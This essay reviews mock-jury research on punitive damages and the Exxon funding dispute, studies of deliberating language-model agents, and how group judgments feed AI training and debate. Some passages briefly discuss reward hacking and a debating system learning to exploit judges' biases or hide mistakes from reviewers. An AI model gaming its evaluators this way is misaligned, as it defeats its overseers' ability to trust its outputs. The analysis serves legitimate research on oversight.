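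Exxon then cited the research in its own appeal. Vidmar reports that other companies cited it to the Supreme Court in *State Farm*, that the Court had mentioned some of it in passing in 2001, and that a federal judge called the book "pathbreaking." Twenty-one social scientists and legal scholars filed a brief in *State Farm* arguing that the findings did not justify the authors' broad policy claims. Vidmar and Theodore Eisenberg, two of the leading critics, drafted the brief, so they had also taken a side in litigation.

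Exxon's case reached the Supreme Court in 2008, after an appeals court had reduced the award to $2.5 billion. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the Court cut it to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The Court was applying maritime law, which federal judges largely make themselves, so the one-to-one limit did not automatically apply to other cases. In footnote 17, the Court listed several of the mock-jury studies, including *Deliberating About Dollars*, and wrote that because Exxon had partly funded the research, "we decline to rely on it." In *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* (Mauro, 2008), a lawyer involved in the case predicted that this would become "the great mystery footnote of the decade."

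The Court nevertheless agreed with the researchers that the real problem with punitive damages was their unpredictability, but it relied instead on survey figures Eisenberg's team had published, especially the mean ratio of 2.90 and the standard deviation of 13.81. It also assumed that most of the unpredictable awards were too high, saying it had no basis to think deliberation often produced awards that were too low. The Phoenix data would have been relevant to that assumption, but the Court had set them aside.

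Both sides of the academic dispute were unhappy with the result. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, 2010) argued that its authors' figures did not support the Court's concern and that the high, variable ratio was a statistical artifact. A ratio can be very large because the compensation is tiny. One Florida jury awarded $1 in compensation and $14,000 in punitive damages, and adding a case like that to the 438 jury awards would raise their mean ratio by about 32. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* (Hersch and Viscusi) criticized the Court for using a median to set an upper limit, since half of all awards are above the median by definition, including those for the worst conduct.

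### Is the funding a reason to discount the results?

The Court did not explain footnote 17 further, but a good argument supports it. A company facing a $5 billion judgment can afford to commission many studies, and its opponents usually cannot. If judges accepted such research without question, every large defendant would have a reason to pay for it. Judges are also poorly placed to notice subtle flaws in an experiment's design, so a simple rule may protect them better than trying to evaluate each study.

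A sponsor can influence research without anyone falsifying data, by supporting scholars who already doubt juries or by paying for experiments on jurors' mistakes but not on what jurors do well. Checking the published experiments cannot show what unfunded studies would have found. Vidmar asked how Exxon had chosen which studies to fund, and noted that most of the funded studies appeared in student-edited law reviews rather than peer-reviewed journals.

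A study's funding source does not show that its results are wrong. Vidmar, one of the harshest critics of the experiments, judged them on their merits. Some of the findings were also of little use to Exxon. Jurors' strong agreement about blame makes them look more competent, and the researchers conceded that the severity shift might reflect the benefits of discussion. If courts refused to consider any sponsored research, they could also be left with less evidence, since few organizations besides such sponsors will pay for hundreds of mock juries. Horvitz & Levy's *NY Times Story on Exxon Shipping Footnote 17* (2008) summarizes the journalist Adam Liptak's suggestion that the footnote may be part of a wider retreat from empirical research at the Court.

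Studies by researchers with no connection to Exxon are the most useful check on this finding. Kaplan and Miller reported higher punitive awards from unanimous juries in 1987, before the oil spill, and Diamond and Casper found that deliberation raised antitrust awards in a study published two years before the Valdez verdict, so Exxon's appeal cannot have influenced either result. These studies support the direction of the shift, but they were smaller or concerned compensation. The evidence that deliberation can raise punitive awards several-fold, and make them less predictable than the median of jurors' judgments before deliberation, comes mainly from the experiment that Exxon funded.

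## Experiments with groups of language models that deliberate

Researchers can run thousands of discussions among language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for far less money than hundreds of human mock juries cost. Each participant, called an agent, is a running copy of a model that receives the case and the other agents' messages as text and writes a reply. Researchers can then compare the group's answer with the answers models give separately, much as Schkade and colleagues did with people.

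There appears to be no published experiment in which language models set damages, fines or other unbounded amounts both before and after a discussion. Two recent projects come close. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models judged 500 invented criminal cases, but each simulated juror decided alone, and the severity scale stopped at 15. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a single simulated judge calculates compensation and a penalty. The experiments with group discussion use ratings or verdicts. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's ratings and verdicts are much less erratic than their dollar awards.

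### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ) moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would produce a greater benefit. In one condition, a model working alone rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then each gave a final rating in private.

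Groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than single models did. The difference came from "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. When the harm was less direct, as in flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, discussion made no significant difference. In the personal dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 80 percent. For example, if a single model gave a rating of 5 or more 30 percent of the time, a model in a group would do so about 44 percent of the time. All six models shifted in this direction, with Gemma 3 shifting the most. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

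Human groups also accept such trade-offs more readily than individuals do, though perhaps for different reasons. Marta Rokosz and colleagues found that people in groups give more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues report a different pattern for almost every model. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when this had the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of acts with worse outcomes.

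These explanations are less certain than the main result. The paper says that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but five of its six estimates for individual models are negative. Elsewhere it describes negative estimates as increases, so the direction of some effects is unclear. The paper also compares a single answer with an answer given after six rounds, so some of the shift might come from extended reasoning, whether or not other agents are involved. The human experiments on punitive damages didn't resolve this question either.

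A one-way shift on a bounded scale does not match the Phoenix punishment ratings, which rose in serious cases and fell in mild ones. It looks more like a rhetorical asymmetry. Researchers could test this by checking whether discussion also raises acceptability in the dilemmas where single models condemn the act most strongly. If the cause were polarization, acceptability should fall in those cases.

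### A direct test of group polarization

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce polarization in a simulation based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents started with assigned opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings. The average started at 1.5, so polarization would have moved it toward 3.

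Across 24 runs with three models, the average change was only −0.09. The researchers then repeated the runs, each time adding one of five sentences to every agent's description. Four of the sentences represented proposed causes of polarization, and the fifth represented pressure to conform, which the researchers expected to reduce polarization.

| Added instruction | Expected effect on the shift | Measured effect |
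|---|---|---|
| Say what you actually think | Increase | +0.09 |
| New arguments persuade you more easily | Increase | +0.19 |
| You care about this question | Increase | −0.08 |
| The question is one of fact, not opinion | Increase | −0.03 |
| You would rather not hold the group up | Decrease | −0.23 |

The researchers considered only the effect of conformity pressure large and consistent enough to be established. Telling agents to say what they thought made discussions about two and a half times as long, but their opinions stayed near the middle of the starting range.

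The result for new arguments does not rule out a meaningful increase. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 90 percent interval from about −0.02 to +0.40. The wording of the agents' descriptions also affected the results. With one version, the average change without any added instruction was −0.44 instead of −0.09.

In 21 of the 24 runs without an added instruction, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, as we would expect if the agents simply compromised. The mean and median of the starting opinions were both 1.5, so averaging would have produced no shift from either. Human jurors compromise too, but averaging could not explain the Phoenix awards.

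Liu and colleagues also assigned the agents' opinions, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues let each model form its own. An agent told to start at 0 may have no reason for that position and may give it up as soon as another agent proposes a compromise. Such a simulation can show that a proposed cause fails to polarize these agents, but not that it fails to polarize people.

### Deadlock and easy agreement

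Other groups of agents hardly compromised. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror in a murder trial gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve agents received the film's evidence and descriptions of its jurors. In some runs they also received the film's starting votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty. All twelve agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout.

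Of 18 runs, 17 ended in a hung jury. The other, in which Llama agents had no assigned votes, ended in an acquittal. The table shows the average number of vote changes per run, with each average taken over three runs.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes and an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

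Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from others because it used only two models, whose training differs in many undisclosed ways.

The character descriptions may have caused much of the deadlock. They call the dissenter "unshakeable in his commitment to justice" and one of his opponents "absolutely certain the boy is guilty," so an agent that changed its vote would have broken character. The program also declared a hung jury after three successive votes without a change. The shortest runs lasted 36 turns, an average of three per juror.

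The film is also a poor guide to what human jurors would do. In the real trials Kalven and Zeisel studied, the first-ballot majority nearly always won, so a jury split eleven to one for conviction would usually convict. The agents differed from typical human jurors mainly in that the dissenter did not give in, since a lone human dissenter would usually also have failed to persuade the others.

In a different setup, agents reached full agreement far more often than people did. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's starting answer to an agent. Shao ran the agents, all copies of a DeepSeek model, in both an ordinary chat mode and a mode that reasons at length before answering. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 percent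 of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the agent groups in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode.

The agents often agreed on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) likewise found that agents' revised answers followed their peers' answers more closely than people's revised answers did. This is the most direct comparison with human groups that started from the same views, though a logic puzzle is not a moral question.

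The order in which models speak can matter as much as their arguments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then exchanged explanations, GPT-4.1 seldom changed its verdict. When it was paired with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3 percent of the disputes and Claude in 28 percent. When it was paired with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in fewer than 1 percent and Gemini in 41 percent.

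When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became much more compliant. The pair agreed in the first round almost 90 percent of the time if Claude answered first, but only 40 percent if GPT-4.1 did. A researcher who tried only one procedure could conclude that GPT-4.1 is stubborn or that it is easily led, depending on the procedure.

In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1's tendency to keep its initial verdict probably made the agreed verdicts more lenient. It initially cleared the person telling the story in 79 to 85 percent of disputes, whereas the other two models did so in 51 to 56 percent. If GPT-4.1 rarely changes its verdict and its partner often does, the two will tend to agree on GPT-4.1's initial verdict. An unusually firm human juror could move an award in the same way, but Schkade and colleagues found a shift across hundreds of juries with randomly varying members, so it did not depend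 on a particular juror.

*AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (UNC School of Law, 2025) describes a public demonstration in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also agreed easily. They unanimously acquitted a teenager in a case based on a real one in which the judge had found the defendant guilty. A single case cannot show whether their discussion affected the verdict.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

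One hope for deliberation is that members will pool what they know. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 issues from the news. They broke each case into short factual statements, gave each agent only some of them, and assigned it a position for or against. Another model marked the facts whose omission could change how someone understood or judged the case. The agents, all copies of one model in the main experiment, then discussed the case for three rounds.

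By the last round, between 22 and 72 percent of these critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read which messages. The agents' positions converged at the same time. A control condition suggests that discussion caused much of the loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their answers three times without seeing other agents' answers lost 19 percent of the critical facts, compared with 68 percent for agents that held a discussion.

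A group may leave a fact out of its final answer without having forgotten it, since any summary leaves things out. Wan and colleagues therefore also used ethical disputes with a clear answer that a single model got right when it had all the facts. Groups whose members each started with only some of the facts got about a fifth of these disputes wrong. Dividing the facts may have caused some of these errors, and this problem may be less serious for real jurors, who all hear the same evidence.

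Human groups also tend to neglect information that only one member has. But the persuasive-arguments explanation of human polarization assumes that members gain reasons from one another, whereas here the agents' positions converged while the number of reasons fell. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but did little to preserve the facts, so a group that keeps arguing is not necessarily still considering its evidence.

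The agents' final majority often matched the answer the same model gave when asked the question directly, without a group. Wan and colleagues found a match in 59 to 76 percent of cases, even though they had given the agents different facts and opposing positions. If the two possible answers were equally common, chance alone would produce a match about half the time.

### Why copies of one model are not independent jurors

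One version of Shao's puzzle experiment provides a simple test of independence because agents could not read each other's messages. The agents started from different people's answers, but in reasoning mode all members of a group still gave the same final answer 91 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers might have wrongly attributed this agreement to discussion.

Copies of a model can give different answers because the program usually chooses each word partly at random. But asking six copies is more like asking one juror the same question six times than like asking six jurors. Averaging the answers gives a better estimate of the model's usual answer by reducing the random variation, but it does not remove the model's leanings, which come from training and are the same in every copy.

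Statisticians express this loss with the average correlation ρ between the participants' errors. If *n* participants are equally accurate, their combined opinion is worth about as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent participants. When ρ is 0, six people count as six, and the square-root rule for independent jurors applies. When ρ is 1, six count as one.

Several teams have measured ρ for models that evaluate other systems' answers or label data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)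 found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.53, six judges are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred to about 1.9. The *SynthAVE* judges could differ in their prompts, so identical copies with the same instructions may do even worse. These measurements come from tasks where reference answers define what counts as an error. Proper punishment has no reference answer, but averaging would not remove a shared leaning there either.

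Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. Six judges with a correlation of 0.34 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In Wan and colleagues' experiment on news issues, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts after three rounds, while groups of three different GPT models kept 36 percent.

Because of this dependence, nearly identical punishment ratings from fifty groups of copies would mainly show that the model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. A developer collecting scores for training might mistake this consistency for strong agreement. The agreement about blame in Austin and Phoenix was more informative because it came from thousands of different people.

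## What the findings imply for training AI on group verdicts

A developer who distrusts the agreement of fifty copies of a model can collect judgments from people instead. Several projects turn many people's judgments into guidance or training data for AI systems, though in some of them the people never talk to each other. None of the projects below involves a group agreeing on an amount with no upper limit, so we don't know whether the severity shift carries over to them. The claims that follow about amounts are inferred from the jury experiments.

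### How group judgments enter training

Jury learning simulates juries without deliberation. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jury Learning* that developers usually settle disagreements among labelers (the people who judge training examples) by majority vote, which overrides minority groups. Their system learns to predict how each labeler would judge a new example, such as an online comment that may be toxic. The developer decides what kinds of people should sit on the jury. The system then repeatedly draws labelers who fit, predicts their judgments and averages them within each simulated jury. Its verdict is the median of those averages.

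On a bounded scale, this method works much like a statistical jury. If a developer adapted it to dollar amounts, a few predicted jurors with enormous figures could inflate the averages of most of the juries, so the developer would do better to use the median within each jury too.

Other projects let the public shape the written rules that a model learns to follow. In Constitutional AI, a model supervises its own training by applying principles that people supply. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) opened the drafting of principles to the public in *Collective Constitutional AI*. According to *C3AI* (2025), people proposed guidelines and voted on them, and the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public model as performing as well as the original or even better, but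 cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person privately ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained the ranking, so participants could not talk one another into a harsher view. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model used the disagreements to propose changes to the document, and OpenAI adopted some of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

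The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses AI to mediate human discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model drafts statements the group might accept, and a second predicts how strongly members would endorse each one. Members criticize the draft, and the system revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated the machine above human mediators. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that groups using it converged toward a common position and argues for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence over the final statement.

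A statement that most members endorse may be vaguer than what any of them believed, which would make it a poor training example. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that common ground could also mean an agreed account of where members disagree, and a developer could learn more from that than from a compromise. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written summaries of a group's views systematically underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the contributions.

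Some newer projects send an AI agent to the discussion in each person's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compared this with direct discussion and asked participants whether their agent should defend their opinions or adapt them in response to new information. Their answers partly determine how far a group of these agents can shift.

Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. That decision can serve as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to assign rewards to answers, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models on an AI judge's verdicts.

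### Judgments before and after discussion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge AI debates better after talking to each other. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They then read a debate between two AI systems and chose again. Some then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four and chose a third time.

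In the discussion groups, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after the debate and was 62 percent after the discussion. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting on their private answers. Plain voting reached 62.5 percent, and voting weighted by confidence reached 65 percent. Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains, but this is partly because the voting groups started lower, at 43 and 46 percent. The voting groups' final accuracy was close to that of the people who had talked, so discussion seems to have caused little loss of accuracy and no measurable gain.

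The effect of deliberation on AI judges' accuracy depended on the makeup of the panel. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus. It rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven, drawn from five different models, that discussed the debate without having to agree. Every question had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how discussion affects judgments about values.

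*Judgment Sieve* (2023) used discussion to improve the instructions for labelers. Crowd workers rated the toxicity of comments or the similarity of pairs of words, giving a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Separate groups of two or three people then discussed individual items and wrote guidelines to prevent similar disagreements. New workers who received the guidelines disagreed significantly less about the most disputed tenth of the items. Across all items, disagreement did not fall and may have risen slightly.

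Some of the improvement on the disputed items could be an artifact, because items chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it when measured again. But disagreement on the same items did not drop significantly when workers were given more context instead of the guidelines, so the guidelines probably helped. The experiment measured disagreement but not whether ratings rose or fell. One group wrote that "demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." A rule like that could reduce disagreement by making all the labelers more severe.

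Many datasets contain labels that people settled through review. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) had two annotators label 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, and they disagreed about 489. One author then proposed a label for every post, a second checked it, and the two discussed any differences until they agreed. In the disputed cases, the final label matched the first annotator's 164 times, the second's 245 times and neither's 80 times. A reviewed label can therefore fall outside the original opinions, as some Phoenix awards did. But nobody can tell whether the 80 labels show a shift or a better reading of the guidelines, because the categories are unordered and the reviewers did not record their reasons.

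High agreement after people have seen the preferred answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *DeliChess* (2026) reports that trainee annotators matched a set of reference labels 65 percent of the time at first, and 92 percent after they saw those labels and revised their work. The paper cautions against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

The best before-and-after data on contested policy questions come from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compiles results for 65 proposals from four American polls, including one about how chatbots should behave. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13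 after deliberation, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31. These changes are small, but they suggest that discussing values need not drive people apart.

### More juries, same shift

Suppose a developer trains a model on amounts that deliberating groups have chosen, such as fines for imaginary companies. Let *s* be the typical award of a statistical jury in a given case, *k* the factor by which discussion usually raises it, and *e* the chance variation of one jury. Then

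log(award) = log *s* + log *k* + *e*

If the developer averages the logarithms from *n* juries, and σ is the standard deviation of *e*, the average squared distance from log *s* is

σ²/*n* + (log *k*)²

Using more juries reduces the error from random variation between juries, but not the error from the shift that deliberation produces. In the Phoenix data, the 90th percentile of deliberated awards was about 50 times the 10th, which implies a σ of about 0.66 in base-10 logarithms if the logarithms follow a bell curve. In the five most severe cases, deliberated awards were about 4.4 times the awards made without deliberation.

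| Juries averaged | Chance error (one standard deviation, as a factor) | Shift in the most severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 4.4 |

The shift is hard to notice among the chance errors in a single jury's award. Averaging the awards of a thousand juries gives a very precise figure that is still more than four times the silent award. The developer would not discover this by testing the model on juries held back from training, because their awards would contain the same shift and a model that had learned it perfectly would get an excellent score.

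*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction for debate. Enough sampling can overcome random errors in human answers, but when people are systematically wrong about a question, the system has to ask them a different one. The severity shift is also systematic, whether or not it is an error.

Dividing every award by a constant would not remove the shift, because the ratio of jury awards to the silent level was about 4.4 in the most severe cases but only about 1.7 in the five mildest. Dividing by 4.4 would reduce awards in the mildest cases to about 40 percent of the silent level, while dividing by 1.7 would leave awards in the most severe cases at 2.6 times that level. Comparing the draft's averages for individuals and juries instead gives ratios of about 4.9 and 1.2 for the severe and mild cases, so a single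 factor fails on that comparison too. A curve that corrected severe cases more than mild ones might work, but to fit it the developer would need private judgments for a range of cases, and could then train on those judgments directly.

A model trained to minimize squared error in dollars predicts the mean award instead of the median, which can add a further upward shift when awards are scattered. On the same bell-curve assumption, the mean would be about 1.6 times the median for statistical juries and 3.2 times for deliberating ones. Training on the logarithms of the awards avoids this inflation, but not the shift that deliberation produces.

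### Comparing cases and comparing answers

Developers often train models on comparisons instead of amounts. A person says which of two items is better, and a second model learns a score *r* for each item that makes the observed choices likely. A common formula is

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If discussion multiplied every award by four, the company that owed more before would still owe more afterward, and training on the order of the awards would be unaffected. Unequal shifts do no damage either, as long as they don't move one case past another.

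In the Phoenix study, deliberation rarely changed which of two cases received the higher award. Schkade and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the fifteen cases' awards before and after deliberation. With fifteen cases and no ties, that means a case would typically move about two places, and roughly 15 percent of all pairs would change order. The severity shift should therefore distort comparisons between cases much less than dollar amounts.

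But that order comes from about 27 juries per case, and a training set may have only one verdict per item. Suppose the typical award in one case is four times that in another. If one deliberating jury hears each case, the Phoenix spread implies that the two awards would be in the wrong order about 26 percent of the time. For statistical juries with the same gap, the figure would be about 16 percent.

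Discussion can also make it easier to compare severe cases with mild ones, because it raised severe awards more. If the award in a severe case would be four times that in a mild one without discussion, multiplying the severe award by 4.4 and the mild one by 1.7 would widen the gap to about tenfold. Deliberating juries would then reverse the order only about 14 percent of the time. The extra scatter does the most harm to comparisons between cases of similar severity, which are also the ones a model can learn most from.

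A single group could judge both cases, using the same conversion from severity to dollars for each. This should make the comparison more reliable, although judging cases side by side can change the result, as it did when people compared injuries with financial losses.

A more serious limit is that when developers train a chatbot on comparisons, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, not two different cases. Suppose a group must choose between an answer recommending a $1 million fine and one recommending $3 million. Before discussion, its median member favors $1 million and would pick the first. If discussion moves the group to $4 million, it will pick the second. This comparison contains the full severity shift, and a model trained on many like it would learn to recommend larger fines. Comparisons protect against the shift only when people compare two cases, or two answers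 that do not differ in severity.

### When one side of a debate is easier to argue

A rhetorical asymmetry would affect a judged debate in much the same way. Suppose two AI systems argue about whether a penalty should be severe or lenient, and a judge with no leaning would choose the better-supported side 70 percent of the time, at odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that severity is easier to argue for, which multiplies the severe side's odds of winning by 1.5. The chances become:

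| Side with the better case | Severe side wins | Lenient side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 78% | 22% |
| Lenient | 39% | 61% |

A system with the better case wins 78 percent of the time when it argues for severity and 61 percent when it argues for leniency. If each side has the better case equally often, the severe side still wins about 58 percent of debates. The reward therefore depends partly on which side a system is assigned.

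If the developer assigns sides at random and each system argues both equally often, the severe side's advantage cancels out in comparisons between systems. The verdicts would still favor severity, so a model trained to give the winning answers would learn it. A system allowed to choose its side would learn to choose the severe one. Even a system that cannot choose would learn that some arguments, such as the remark that $1 million is less than four days' profit, win more often than others.

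Requiring honesty would not remove the problem, because that remark can be true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. Training could also make the advantage larger than it is among human jurors, who do not practice an argument thousands of times. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

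Existing experiments give only indirect evidence about such an asymmetry. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven identical models, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up 16.5 percent of the time, while those with an incorrect minority view switched to the correct one 8.6 percent of the time, so false claims seemed to have the advantage. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 11 and 28 percent respectively, so the advantage depended partly on who was judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found differences between judges. Debate helped people judge factual claims better than advice from a single AI system did, but people with mainstream beliefs benefited most. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn more generally in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

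The UK institute's post proposes a defense for questions of fact. One debater may overrule the human answers on a small fraction of questions, so the opponent can win only with an argument that holds even if a few of those answers are wrong. This defense depends on errors being rare. In Phoenix, 83 percent of the non-zero awards exceeded the jury's median. If severe arguments have a similar advantage in debates about amounts, that advantage would affect far more than a small fraction of the answers.

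A developer could measure the advantage of arguing for a higher award by first asking a large panel privately what a company should pay. If the median were $1 million, two equally capable systems would then debate whether the right amount is above or below that figure, in front of judges from the same population as the panel. If neither side had an advantage, about half the judges should choose each. If 65 percent choose "above," the debate has moved them. They might have learned something about that case, so the developer should repeat the test with many cases, including some in which a mitigating fact is easy to overlook. If "above" had an advantage in nearly all of them, that would suggest that the scale or the form of argument caused it, rather than the facts.

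### What private judgments leave out

The silent award has been the baseline so far, but a developer may have good reasons to prefer people's views after discussion, because private survey answers can be shallow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined the instructions that 1,500 people wrote for an imaginary AI system and concluded that the instructions reflected "top of mind" preferences, which recent news could easily have influenced. OpenAI notes a similar limitation of its own survey, in which participants judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It says better methods would allow more time for deliberation.

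Discussion can also bring out the reasons behind a judgment. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people decide who should receive a kidney, found that talking with participants revealed aspects of their moral reasoning that surveys often miss. A median of numbers also leaves out this reasoning. Reasons may also lead to principles that people like better. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which learns principles for AI from people's reasons and values, 40 of 51 participants preferred the resulting principles to a rival set for governing AI.

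Hewitt and colleagues go further and treat the opinion changes in deliberative polls as a standard of good influence. They had 4,088 Americans talk to chatbots. About three quarters discussed the policy proposals from the polls, and the rest discussed travel. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but only among people who discussed the proposals. Hewitt and colleagues count this in the chatbots' favor, because poll participants had heard balanced information and opposing views before they changed their minds.

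Schkade and colleagues had looked at a similar movement and doubted that it was an improvement. Both views could be right, because deliberative polls differ from the Phoenix experiment in almost every relevant way. Poll participants receive vetted materials and can question experts from both sides. They never have to agree on a verdict, and they record their final opinions privately on a bounded scale. The Phoenix juries had half an hour to reach a unanimous dollar figure in a case described on one page. Nobody knows which difference matters most, but the polls suggest that careful organizers can keep much of the benefit of discussion without a general drift toward extreme positions.

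The jury experiments also give less reason to worry about other kinds of judgment. Phoenix juries followed their majorities on whether to punish at all, and deliberation changed their punishment ratings only slightly. Most of the systems described above use votes, rankings, categories or bounded ratings. The severity shift is therefore a reason for caution when groups set amounts or choose between more and less severe answers, but not a reason to avoid all group judgments. Biases that most members share are a separate problem.

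Even Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to reproduce the opinion changes in their benchmark. A chatbot might move opinions in the same direction by different means, and training it on the direction alone would not reward it for using good reasons.

### Collecting group judgments

The easiest precaution is to record each person's private judgment before any discussion, since a shift can't be detected from verdicts alone. Carro and colleagues had to ask for an answer at each stage to learn that the debate had helped and the discussion had not. A second private judgment afterwards would also show whether members believe the verdict.

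A developer who wants to know why opinions moved could show some people how others had judged an item, without any of the arguments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses this kind of design. Participants judge a personal dispute from Reddit. Depending on the condition, they learn what share of the community agreed with them or how certain the others were, and may then revise their answer. If seeing this information changes labels as much as a full discussion does, the discussion probably adds little information.

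Training on the median of the private judgments would avoid the shift and reduce scatter, as the statistical juries in Phoenix showed. But other evidence favors deliberation. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries under new pseudonyms so that members wouldn't realize they had met before. Juries that deliberated were as consistent across similar cases as individuals were, while combining members' opinions without deliberation made decisions less consistent. JD Supra quotes their conclusion that trust in groups is well founded, "but only when they deliberate."

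Hu and colleagues asked whether one jury would treat similar cases alike, while the Phoenix researchers asked whether different juries would treat the same case alike. A jury could be consistent because its members had settled on an unusually harsh view, and Hu and colleagues attribute part of the consistency they found to group polarization, which hardened the initial majority's opinion. Agreement between groups matters more when training data come from many groups. If one standing panel labeled everything, its consistency with itself would matter more, but so would any peculiar view it had adopted.

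Bounded scales limit how far one persuasive member can move the result, and reference cases give the numbers a shared meaning. Workers in the *Judgment Sieve* experiment rated each item by comparing it with five examples, spaced evenly along the scale and chosen because earlier raters had agreed about them. The examples serve as a practical version of a modulus. The developer still has to choose them, and a set of unusually mild examples would make every new item look severe.

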